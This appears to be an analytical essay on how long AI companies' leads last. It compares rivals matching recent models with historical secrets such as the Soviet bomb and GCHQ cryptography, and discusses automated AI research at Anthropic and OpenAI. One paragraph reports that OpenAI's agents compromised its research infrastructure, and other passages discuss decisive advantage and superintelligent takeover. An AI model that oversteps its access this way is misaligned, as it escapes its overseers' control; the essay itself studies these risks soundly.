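| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026 | Selected users | Two rivals were probably ahead within 21 days |

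In July 2025, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. He said that OpenAI would not release a model that good at mathematics for several months. Outsiders could read the model's proofs, and they learned that it was a general reasoning model rather than a specialist one and had used no tools. OpenAI credited new work on reinforcement learning and on letting models think for longer.

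Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. That was too soon for it to have copied OpenAI, so the two companies had reached the same point independently. OpenAI's secrecy about its method gave it no lead over Google.

DeepSeek published DeepSeekMath-V2, a model with the same score, on 27 November. Because software can't easily check proofs, DeepSeek trained one model to find faults in them and rewarded another for writing proofs that passed the first model's checks. DeepSeek took 131 days to match a model it could not use, one day longer than it took to match o1, which was partly on sale.

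The comparison is rough. DeepSeekMath-V2 was a specialized model, so it didn't match everything OpenAI's model could do, and DeepSeek may have started work on proofs before July. Still, if copying a model required access to its answers, DeepSeek should have found OpenAI's model much harder to copy.

Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a group of large American companies so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studies the programme. Twelve launch partners, including Microsoft, Google and Anthropic itself, had the model at first. Companies in China and Russia could never get it.

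Outsiders learned much about what Mythos could do. The UK AI Security Institute found that it solved 73% of a set of expert hacking exercises that no model could solve a year earlier. On ExploitBench, which scores how well models turn software flaws into working attacks, Mythos scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 40.7 and Anthropic's best public model at the time 38.1. Mosk concluded that Mythos was substantially better at such work than any model American or Chinese developers released during the study period.

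Rivals learned much less about how Mythos had gained its hacking ability. Anthropic said that it hadn't trained the model specifically to hack, and that the ability had come from better reasoning about code and greater independence. Rivals therefore had no particular trick to look for and had to keep trying to build a better model in general. This may be why they didn't match Mythos as quickly as they had matched o1.

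The evidence doesn't show how much of the delay came from restricted access and how much from Anthropic having a much better model. OpenAI and Moonshot might have taken just as long if Anthropic had put Mythos on sale.

Mosk's data also show how hard it is to use a secret ability without leaving traces. Public records of software flaws name the companies that disclose them. The partners' disclosures nearly doubled in March, when the partners already had Mythos but Anthropic had not announced the project. By June, their disclosures were more than four times the 2025 average. Someone watching the records closely could have seen that something had changed in March, but not that the cause was an AI model or how Anthropic had built the model.

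While the better model kept its lead, companies with access to it more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed compared with Chinese and Russian technology companies. They used it for defense, but a model that finds flaws first could also help an attacker, who could do a lot of damage in a few months.

On 28 October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in its index, nine points above Google's previous model, Gemini 4 Argon. Only selected users had access to Carbon, so most outsiders learned very little about it beyond its scores.

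On 18 November, Artificial Analysis placed Google's next model, Gemini 4 Neon, third overall, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. If Carbon was still in the ranking, both had passed it within three weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI would have needed months to train their models, so they can't have been responding to Carbon and were about to reach its level anyway.

### Whether an announcement is enough

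An announcement seems to be enough for a strong rival to start copying. The academics who built RoseTTAFold and the DeepSeek researchers who built DeepSeekMath-V2 never had access to the systems they were following. They had a result they could trust and a rough idea of the approach, and both teams matched that result or came close in four to seven months.

A rough idea of the method probably helps rivals more than knowing the result. OpenAI named reinforcement learning as the source of o1's ability, and DeepMind described the main parts of AlphaFold 2. With Mythos, outsiders learned of an extraordinary ability but no specific method, and followers were still behind after more than three months. A company that wanted to publicise a model without helping its rivals would do best to publish scores and nothing about training.

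The leading companies may be able to catch up with each other without even an announcement. Google equalled OpenAI's olympiad score in two days, and rivals matched Gemini 4 Carbon almost as quickly. Withholding a model makes little difference to companies about to build one as good, but more to those further behind, particularly if they rely on distillation.

None of these cases shows what happens when a company says nothing. Silence would deny its rivals proof that something was possible, as OpenAI's did before it announced o1. The comparison is unavoidably one-sided, because outsiders hear about a silent success only if the company eventually talks about it.

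### The pressure to release

A company that keeps a model secret can't sell it or use it to attract investors, customers or researchers. Companies therefore have a reason to announce a model even when they don't intend to sell it soon. OpenAI's olympiad model earned no money from customers in July 2025, but the announcement was good publicity.

Waiting to release a model also uses up the time when it is worth most. American rivals have usually beaten the leading model within three or four months. If a company holds its best model back for two of those months, it has only one or two left to sell it as the best available. After that, it has to compete with models that are just as good and sometimes much cheaper. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, less than a third of the price of Fable 5.

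Anthropic said in April that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available, but it gave access to IBM on 19 May and to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries on 2 June. A week later, by Epoch AI's dates, it released Fable 5 to the public, and the model immediately ranked first on Epoch AI's index. Mythos Preview itself stayed off general sale, but a model better than anything Anthropic's rivals had on sale reached ordinary customers, and therefore distillers, about two months after the announcement.

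Anthropic might have moved more slowly if its lead had been longer or it had needed the money less. Restricted access could also become more profitable than it was under Glasswing, which Anthropic supported with up to $100 million of free use. A few large customers might pay enough for a model that nobody else could buy. But each new customer is another place outputs can leak from, and the more a company relies on such sales, the closer it comes to an ordinary release.

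For now, these pressures make it hard for any company to keep a much better model to itself for long. They would be weaker for a company that gained more by using the model for its own research than by selling it.

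## How long earlier strategic secrets lasted

Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether one of them has hidden a major method for years. Governments have hidden many technical secrets, some of which are now public. In most of the famous cases, rivals knew that a technology existed and had to work out how to build it. In a few, mostly in cryptography, outsiders didn't know the technology existed.

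The dates in the table are for the first test, launch, entry into service or publication.

| Technology | First holder | Rival or rediscoverer | Lag | Did others know it existed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water-powered cotton spinning | Britain, 1771 | Germany, 1784 | 13 years | Yes |
| Battleship with only big main guns | Britain, 1906 | Germany, 1909 | 3 years | Yes |
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years | Yes |
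| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 or November 1955 | 9 months or 3 years | Yes |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months | Yes |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 3 weeks | Yes |
| Stealth combat aircraft | United States, 1983 | China, 2017 | 34 years | Yes |
| Powerful fighter engine | United States, mid-1970s | China, about 2010 | About 35 years | Yes |
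| Idea of public-key cryptography | Britain, 1970 | American academics, 1976 | 6 years | No |
| First practical public-key cipher | Britain, 1973 | American academics, 1977 | 4 years | No |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, 1974 | Israeli academics, 1990 | 16 years | No |

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a similar table of technology races, covering nuclear weapons, satellites, human spaceflight and long-range missiles. The runner-up was usually a few months to a few years behind. Bostrom inferred that such a lead would leave one project alone at the front if AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks. If the change took decades, several projects would probably go through it together.

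The first American satellite launched 119 days after Sputnik, and R1's release came 130 days after o1's announcement. In both cases the follower was nearly ready. The United States had announced its own satellite project in 1955, and DeepSeek was already building V3 when OpenAI announced o1. The Soviet Union was much further from having an atomic bomb in 1945, so that case is better evidence of what a copier needs.

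### How the Soviet Union got the bomb

In early 1942, the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American, British and German journals had stopped mentioning nuclear fission. He guessed that physicists in those countries were working on it in secret, and wrote to Stalin that April to urge him to start a project. He was right about the Americans. For example, the discoverers of plutonium withheld the details from the *Physical Review* until after the war, according to Bernstein's *Secrets*.

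Flyorov's letter may have achieved little. A veteran of the Soviet project thought that it may have played some role, according to Physics Today's *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*, but Soviet spies were reporting on the British and German projects at about the same time. The silence was informative only because physicists normally published their results. Leading AI companies now publish so little about their methods that a rival would learn less from one more missing paper.

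Soviet spies sent Moscow a secret British report in the autumn of 1941 that found a bomb was feasible. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick, and the Soviet Union did nothing with the report for about a year. The most useful information came later from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. He told the Soviets that plutonium splits spontaneously, which ruled out using it in the simplest kind of bomb, and in June 1945 he gave them a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. By the end of the war the secret police had about 10,000 pages of reports in their safes, according to a Soviet physicist quoted in *Notes on Dark Sun*.

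The historian David Holloway, who wrote the standard account of the Soviet project, reported that without spying the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 (his book is summarised in Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb*, 1995). The lag would have been about five and a half to seven and a half years instead of four. Espionage therefore saved the Soviets a good deal of time, but most of the lag remained even though they had the bomb's design before the Americans tested it.

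They also had the Smyth Report, an official history of the project that the United States published within days of bombing Nagasaki. It described in general terms the methods that had worked for producing uranium and plutonium, but not how to set off a plutonium bomb. The Soviets quickly translated it, working mainly from the second edition. The Americans had removed a sentence from that edition about an effect that nearly stopped their reactors, but the Soviet translators put it back. Holloway doesn't estimate how much time the report saved. It probably helped mainly by letting the Soviets, who also had Fuchs's data, try fewer methods at once than the Americans had.

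The bombing of Hiroshima probably made the biggest difference to the Soviet bomb project. In early 1945 about 1,000 people were working on it, and in May its leaders asked for only about 400 more. Stalin's spies had already told him that a bomb was possible, but he didn't make the project the country's highest priority until two weeks after Hiroshima. By 1951 it employed more than 600,000 people, according to Holloway in *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018).

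About half of those 600,000 people were looking for uranium or mining it. In August 1945 the Soviet Union didn't know where it would get enough. American troops had removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that was about to come under Soviet control, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, claimed that December that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium supply. But Soviet scientists had found another 100 tons hidden in a German town. Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific director, reportedly said this saved a year in building their first experimental reactor. In 1946 the Soviets found large deposits in East Germany.

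Even with enough ore, the Soviets had to shut down their first plutonium-producing reactor for a year. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947. When he showed Stalin the plutonium for the first test in 1949, Stalin asked how many more charges there were, and Kurchatov said this was all the plutonium they had. The shortage of material, more than any remaining secret about the design, probably decided when the Soviet Union could test its bomb.

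After the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb was a much easier step for the Soviet Union. Fuchs had passed on an early American idea for one, but the idea turned out to be misleading, and Holloway found no evidence of later leaks. After Fuchs's arrest, Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, said he hoped Fuchs had told the Russians everything he knew about the hydrogen bomb, because this would set them back several years.

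The Soviet Union nevertheless tested a hydrogen bomb nine months after the United States. It used a different design and yielded 400 kilotons, compared with roughly 10 megatons for the American device. In November 1955 the Soviets tested a 1.6-megaton bomb with features similar to the American design, as the physicist Rudolf Peierls explained in The New York Review of Books. By either date, they matched the hydrogen bomb faster than they had matched the fission bomb, even though spying had given them useful help only with the fission bomb. They now had the reactors, the factories and an experienced team.

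### Why a design was not enough

In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie, writing with Graham Spinardi, attributes much of the difficulty countries had in copying the atomic bomb to tacit knowledge. In 1942, Oppenheimer thought three experienced physicists and about three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years after the first plans for Los Alamos, its technical staff numbered about 3,000, mostly because the engineering was much harder than anyone had expected.

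The British had a better start than the Soviets. More than twenty of their scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote down from memory how to build the plutonium bomb. The British still took five years to make one. Nobody on the team knew how to make crucibles that molten plutonium wouldn't attack, for example. The explosive charges also shrank unevenly as they cooled, so the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape. They had meant to make an exact copy but changed the design twice, partly because they thought it unsafe for a plane to take off with a complete bomb.

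MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories. The designers said that their computer models were only approximations and that judging when to trust them took years of experience. One had tried to write a secret textbook of bomb design and given up. Many of the designers had a reason to stress experience because they were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests, but colleagues who favoured a ban didn't deny that experience mattered.

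The dates that MacKenzie gives for each country's programme can be turned into rough durations.

| Country | Years from start of project to first fission test | Years from fission test to hydrogen test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 4 | 4 |
| Britain | 5 | 5 |
| France | 5 | 8 |
| China | 9 | 3 |

Every follower took longer than the United States to build a fission bomb, even though each knew that it would work. Three of the four then moved on to the hydrogen bomb faster than the United States, which took seven years. That figure is misleading, because President Truman didn't order an all-out effort until 1950. Still, the pattern fits the view that a lack of experience and factories held the followers back the first time, and that a missing idea was a smaller obstacle once they had both.

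Tacit knowledge may also have mattered less than these durations suggest. As MacKenzie and Spinardi point out, the figures for fission bombs include the time spent making the uranium or plutonium, and countries differed in how much they spent and how urgently they worked. Every new nuclear country's first test up to the mid-1990s also seems to have succeeded, although North Korea's first test, in 2006, was much weaker than planned. The earlier successes would be surprising if building a working bomb required skills that only previous bomb-makers had.

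An American experiment supports this doubt. In 1964 the Livermore laboratory asked young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design a bomb from public information. By 1967 they had a design that experts thought would work, but they never had to build it (Nautilus, *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*). Pakistan is said to have received a tested design from China and still needed several years to master it. Iraq bought much of its equipment abroad and had not solved all its problems when it lost the Gulf War in 1991 (Mackenzie and Spinardi 1995, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*).

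### Weapons that took decades to match

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that latecomers had more of an advantage a century ago than they do now. Scholars of international relations have often assumed such an advantage, because latecomers can use the leader's research without paying for it. Britain's battleship *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in under three years. China has had decades to study American stealth fighters, and global trade and the internet should have made imitation easier, but it has found them much harder to match.

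China's first stealth fighter entered service in 2017, 34 years after the first American stealth aircraft and about 11 years after the F-22, the American fighter it most resembles. Hackers helped China develop its fighter, and in 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty in an American court to helping them steal data on American military aircraft. But the early Chinese stealth fighters flew with Russian engines, because China couldn't yet make good enough ones itself.

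Gilli and Gilli attribute the difficulty of copying modern weapons to their growing complexity. In War on the Rocks, they wrote that very small imperfections in a modern aircraft can cause the whole system to fail or make it vulnerable to enemy countermeasures. A thief can learn what a part looks like without learning how to make it precisely enough, or how it affects thousands of other parts.

This is the strongest historical support for expecting a lead to last. It applies to AI mainly where companies depend on hardware. China has found it hard to make chips as good as Nvidia's for much the same reasons that it struggled with jet engines. Training a large model is also complicated, and tiny flaws can have large effects, as when rounding errors held back reinforcement learning in 2025. But software doesn't have to be manufactured. A company that obtains a rival's working code can run an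 exact copy on similar chips, whereas a country that obtains drawings of an engine still needs years of work on metallurgy to build it.

### Secrets nobody knew about

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, wrote two papers arguing that a shared key was unnecessary. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do without one in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found another in 1974. Accounts differ on who devised the 1973 system. NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* (2021) credits Ellis, while Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* credits Cocks.

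Cocks's method depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. In a toy version, the receiver multiplies the primes 3 and 11 and publishes the product, 33, along with an exponent, 3. To send the message 4, someone raises it to the power of 3, which gives 64, and sends the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 31. The receiver raises 31 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. Working out the 7 requires the factors of 33. These are easy to find, but nobody can factor the product of two primes hundreds of digits long on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

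In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea and a method like Williamson's. A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found one essentially the same as Cocks's. None of them knew about GCHQ's work, which the agency kept secret until 1997, when it began publishing the old papers online. Diffie then accepted that the British had made the discoveries independently (Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*).

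GCHQ's head start in public-key cryptography lasted between two and six years, depending on which discovery one counts. Cocks later said that his discovery took him about half an hour, but the head start lasted mainly because few people outside the intelligence agencies were working on cryptography. GCHQ doesn't seem to have gained much from it. The calculations were slow on the computers of the time, and the agency isn't known to have made wide use of the method before academics published it.

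Differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking ciphers, stayed secret for longer. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the coded versions. If some differences appear more often than they would by chance, they reveal information about the key. IBM researchers knew the technique by 1974, while designing the cipher that became the American Data Encryption Standard, and they strengthened the cipher against it. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, already knew about it. IBM agreed to keep the technique secret because other countries could have learned how to attack ciphers from the reasons for the design.

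Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered differential cryptanalysis and published it in 1990. They found that the Data Encryption Standard resisted it surprisingly well and that small changes to the cipher made it much weaker. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed in 1994 that the resistance was deliberate.

Anyone could study the finished cipher during those years. IBM had made its changes in the substitution tables, which looked odd enough that some academics suspected the NSA of planting a weakness. They could see that somebody had chosen the tables for a reason, but they did not work out the reason until 1990. Most of Amodei's compute multipliers could likewise stay hidden inside a model that anyone can use.

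### How well the comparison fits AI

These cryptographic secrets are the closest parallels to an advance that an AI company never announces, and they lasted for years. If AI secrets lasted as long, a company could build a much longer lead than OpenAI had with o1. But there are good reasons to expect shorter lags in AI.

The more people work on a problem, the sooner somebody else will find the same solution. A handful of academics rediscovered public-key cryptography while working on a subject that most of their colleagues ignored, whereas several AI companies spend billions of dollars looking for improvements to the same kind of model. Google DeepMind matched OpenAI's olympiad score within two days, and neither company needed the other's secrets to do it.

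Researchers also move between AI companies, as weapons scientists could not move between rival bomb projects. No member of the American project joined the Soviet one. Britain tried much harder than any AI company could to stop skilled people from leaving. For about a century, until 1824, it banned many craftsmen from emigrating, and from the 1770s it also banned exports of textile machinery. Even so, by 1784 a German merchant was running a water-powered cotton mill near Düsseldorf, which he named Cromford after the English original.

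Americans had been trying to build English cotton-spinning machines from copies and descriptions, without much success. In 1789 Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English mill, sailed to America in disguise, having memorized the designs. He had a mill working in Rhode Island by the end of 1790, because his experience supplied knowledge that the copies lacked. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to a competitor today can do so openly, and will find similar tools and chips at the new job.

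The British bomb suggests that having experienced people doesn't always make copying fast. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, yet it took a year longer to build a bomb than the Soviet Union, which had only documents. Stalin gave his scientists almost anything they asked for, while the British team had to argue with other parts of the government over skilled staff. People who move between companies may help a well-funded rival a great deal but a poorly funded one very little.

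AI has no exact equivalent of uranium. The closest is compute, and a rival without enough of it could be held back for some time. But several companies have plenty, and they can often try a new training method on their own computers the day they learn it. A stolen or rediscovered method should therefore spread among them faster than the bomb spread among countries.

The choice of cases also affects the lags in the table. The table probably makes leads look longer than usual, because people remember the bomb and stealth aircraft, which were important and hard to copy, while secrets that rivals matched within weeks rarely get into history books. The bias is the opposite for hidden discoveries. Historians know about GCHQ's work and IBM's because outsiders eventually made the same discoveries and the people involved admitted having made them earlier. A discovery that no outsider has repeated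 may still be secret, so the typical lag for hidden discoveries could be longer than the table suggests, by an unknown amount.

### What the American monopoly was worth

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years but did not come to dominate the Soviet Union. It had nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948, too few to threaten such a large country seriously, and Stalin knew this from the spy Klaus Fuchs. Some American officials hoped that the bomb would win concessions over Eastern Europe, but the government never worked out a clear strategy for using it that way. Stalin's policy was to show that threats wouldn't work, and he blockaded West Berlin in 1948, while the American monopoly lasted.

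So even a lead of several years in the most destructive weapon ever built doesn't automatically give its holder control over anyone. This seriously weakens arguments that infer a decisive advantage directly from a lead in AI, particularly since a company would have fewer ways than the American government to turn technology into power.

The history of the American nuclear monopoly doesn't rule out that the advantage could have been decisive. The United States chose not to attack the Soviet Union, and members of Grace's reading group disagreed about whether an attack would have worked. Walker, in *Superintelligent takeover*, a magazine article based on Bostrom's book, attributes American restraint to human considerations that might not hold back a dominant AI system. The history also doesn't show what would have happened if the monopoly had lasted 20 years and the stockpile had kept growing.

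An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, doubted that the United States could keep a monopoly on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, any more than it had kept one on the bomb, unless the advantage was decisive immediately. That exception may matter more for AI than it did for the bomb. Pimpale points out in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, while cyberweapons need only a computer. The United States took three years to go from its first bombs to 56. A company whose AI system could do comparable damage through computer networks could, on the first day, run as many copies as its data centres allowed.

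## Research automated inside the company

GCHQ kept its discoveries secret for years in a field that few outsiders studied. An AI company might stay ahead even in a crowded field if its own AI systems did research much faster than its rivals could. o1 was not a test of this, because people did most of the work behind it and OpenAI sold the result.

### How the loop works and what slows it

A strong model can write code, run experiments and find bugs. Researchers who use it get more done, so the company improves its methods sooner and trains a better model, which takes over more of the research. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement, especially when they imagine it running with little human help.

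Making researchers faster doesn't speed up AI progress by the same amount. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a model's ability depends on training compute as well as methods. If better methods normally supply half of all progress, and compute keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra's own estimate was perhaps 2.5 to 3 times.

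Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which every quantity is a multiple of its old level:

speed of progress in methods = research labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

The table applies the equation with research compute held constant. The last column assumes that methods normally supply half of all progress.

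| Research labour | Speed of progress in methods | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 5 times | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 10 times | 3.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 100 times | 12.6 times | 6.8 times |

Doubling overall progress therefore takes somewhat less than ten times the labour. Cotra thought Anthropic might need about ten times, because a company that has moved fast for months has already used up the easier ideas. A tenfold gain here means that each researcher works as if they had ten days for every day outside, which is worth far more than nine new colleagues. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times, though Lifland and colleagues warn that such self-reports may be too optimistic.

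The need for experiments can determine whether the loop speeds up or slows down. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and a company takes 12 months to double the efficiency of its methods. It can then run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, but the next doubling takes more work. Greenblatt's equation gives how long that doubling would take.

| Work needed for the next doubling | Time if only labour matters | Time if experiments also need compute, and compute is fixed |
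|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as much | 7.2 months | 9.8 months |
| 1.5 times as much | 9 months | 12.3 months |
| 2.5 times as much | 15 months | 20.5 months |

In the middle row, the loop accelerates if only labour matters and slows slightly if the company also has to wait for experiments. Real companies keep buying chips, which counteracts the slowdown.

Some stages of research also stay slow. If a fifth of the work has to be done at human speed, research can't go more than five times as fast even if AI does the rest instantly. DeepSeek took 55 days to pretrain V3, and extra researchers could have shortened that only by finding more chips or a more efficient method.

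### What METR found at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9.

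METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But AI could not yet, on its own, contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training, though researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life" of this.

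Tadepalli disputes METR's 80% figure. A company whose researchers get faster has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and METR's point about training compute doesn't rule that out. In Greenblatt's equation, if labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain. That would make AI's share 44%, which is 55% of METR's 80%, and Tadepalli also puts it below half. If AI's share is that low, Anthropic's speed-up depends heavily on chips, and a rival with good models but few chips couldn't reproduce it.

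Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, using public models alone, one could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a jump at Mythos. Including the internal models in the estimate rules that out. Comparisons of released models, such as those on Epoch AI's index, can therefore miss a change of pace inside a company until the company releases its models.

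When METR included models from every developer, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Anthropic may also have spent part of this period catching up with OpenAI and Google, which held the top score on Epoch AI's index through 2025, before Anthropic took it in 2026.

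### What Anthropic kept out of the report

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers go faster. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, some key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

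These don't give rivals a method to copy, as DeepSeek's paper did, but a rival that learned which bottlenecks had turned out not to matter would know where to put its effort. The redactions therefore suggest that Anthropic thinks it knows something its competitors don't. They don't show how useful that knowledge is, since a company would probably protect such data even if its rivals had nearly the same.

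The missing analysis of bottlenecks matters most for predicting how the feedback loop will develop. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. But outsiders can't check whether a shortage of compute for experiments or of easy ideas will soon slow progress.

In August, Anthropic's public report said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less certain, giving a central estimate just below two and saying it was plausible that the true figure was higher. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97 (Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the danger from the models Anthropic had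 in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's safety policy sets that threshold. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met it. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Cotra thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already met the threshold on the evidence of the past year.

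Either way, the threshold compares Anthropic with its own past. A company could meet it and still be level with its rivals.

### OpenAI's account of itself

Two months before METR's report, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), which reports that its coding agents worked fewer hours than its research staff until June. By mid-August they were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $7,000 a day comes to $1.75 million a year, several times a junior researcher's salary, though the AI costs OpenAI less than it charges customers.

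OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hoped to have an automated researcher by March 2028. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot. Attendance fell at sessions that some teams held to help colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

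People still directed the agents' work. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expected that the tasks that were hardest to automate would become the main bottlenecks, and that compute would matter more as other obstacles went away.

Safety problems also slowed the work. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down part of its training system after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it put extra security restrictions on a model called Astra, and the computing time going to models of that class fell by a further 59% in a week. Researchers moved most of the freed compute to other models, so the restriction changed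 what OpenAI worked on more than how much work it did.

OpenAI's figures mostly measure activity, not how much faster its models are improving, and the company warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with them. They therefore can't be compared with METR's 1.9 to determine which company is accelerating more. They do show that OpenAI is also using its models to help develop new ones, which weakens the argument that Anthropic's acceleration will let it pull away from its competitors.

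### Whether the best models will stay inside

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) that researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so the first company whose models can replace them gains the most. It can then use that gain to build better models and extend its lead, a dynamic the paper called "winner takes all". Apollo also expected companies to cut back on outside sales to protect the advantage, possibly keeping some systems internal for their entire service life. It worried that a company could build up great power this way without anyone outside noticing.

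Many AI researchers also expect this secrecy. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including 11 who worked or had worked at leading AI companies. Twenty gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on government. By a looser count, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for themselves.

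The most common reason for expecting secrecy was that a release would help competitors. Ten participants pointed to scarce compute, since chips used to serve customers can't be used for research at the same time. One said that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. Another expected companies to train a large model, keep it, and sell smaller models distilled from it.

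Participants who expected companies to release their models mostly gave financial reasons. A startup founder said that holding a model back is expensive when a company needs to raise another $20 billion every year. Seven participants thought governments would step in, and one imagined the FBI raiding a company that kept such a model to itself.

This is a small group of volunteers. The researchers invited 182 people, some because they had written about AI that improves itself, so people who find the idea silly are probably underrepresented. The volunteers are also scientists, who don't usually decide what their employers sell.

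The money argument has held up fairly well since then. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $17.0 billion and made an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It had also promised to spend $895.4 billion on compute, about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate, so it needs its sales to keep growing very quickly. If research needs as much compute as Greenblatt's equation implies, a company that stopped selling its best models to speed up its research could end up slower, because it would lose the income that buys its chips.

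But Anthropic could afford to hold a model back for a while. It had $131 billion on hand, nearly two years of revenue, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It could also keep selling its older models. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, closing the loop is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. A company that believes this might accept lower sales for a few months if it thought the loop was close to taking off.

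### Whether a shared speed-up changes who leads

The winner-takes-all argument depends on the leader's automated research running faster than everyone else's. If several companies double their pace together, none moves ahead of the others.

The next table shows the lag between two companies that start level and then work for a year at different speeds without learning anything from each other. A speed of 1 is the pace before automation. The lag is the time the leader took to make the progress that separates them.

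| Leader's speed | Rival's speed | Gap after a year, in months of progress at the old pace | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.9 | 1.4 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 | 1 | 10.8 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 5 | 60 | 6 |

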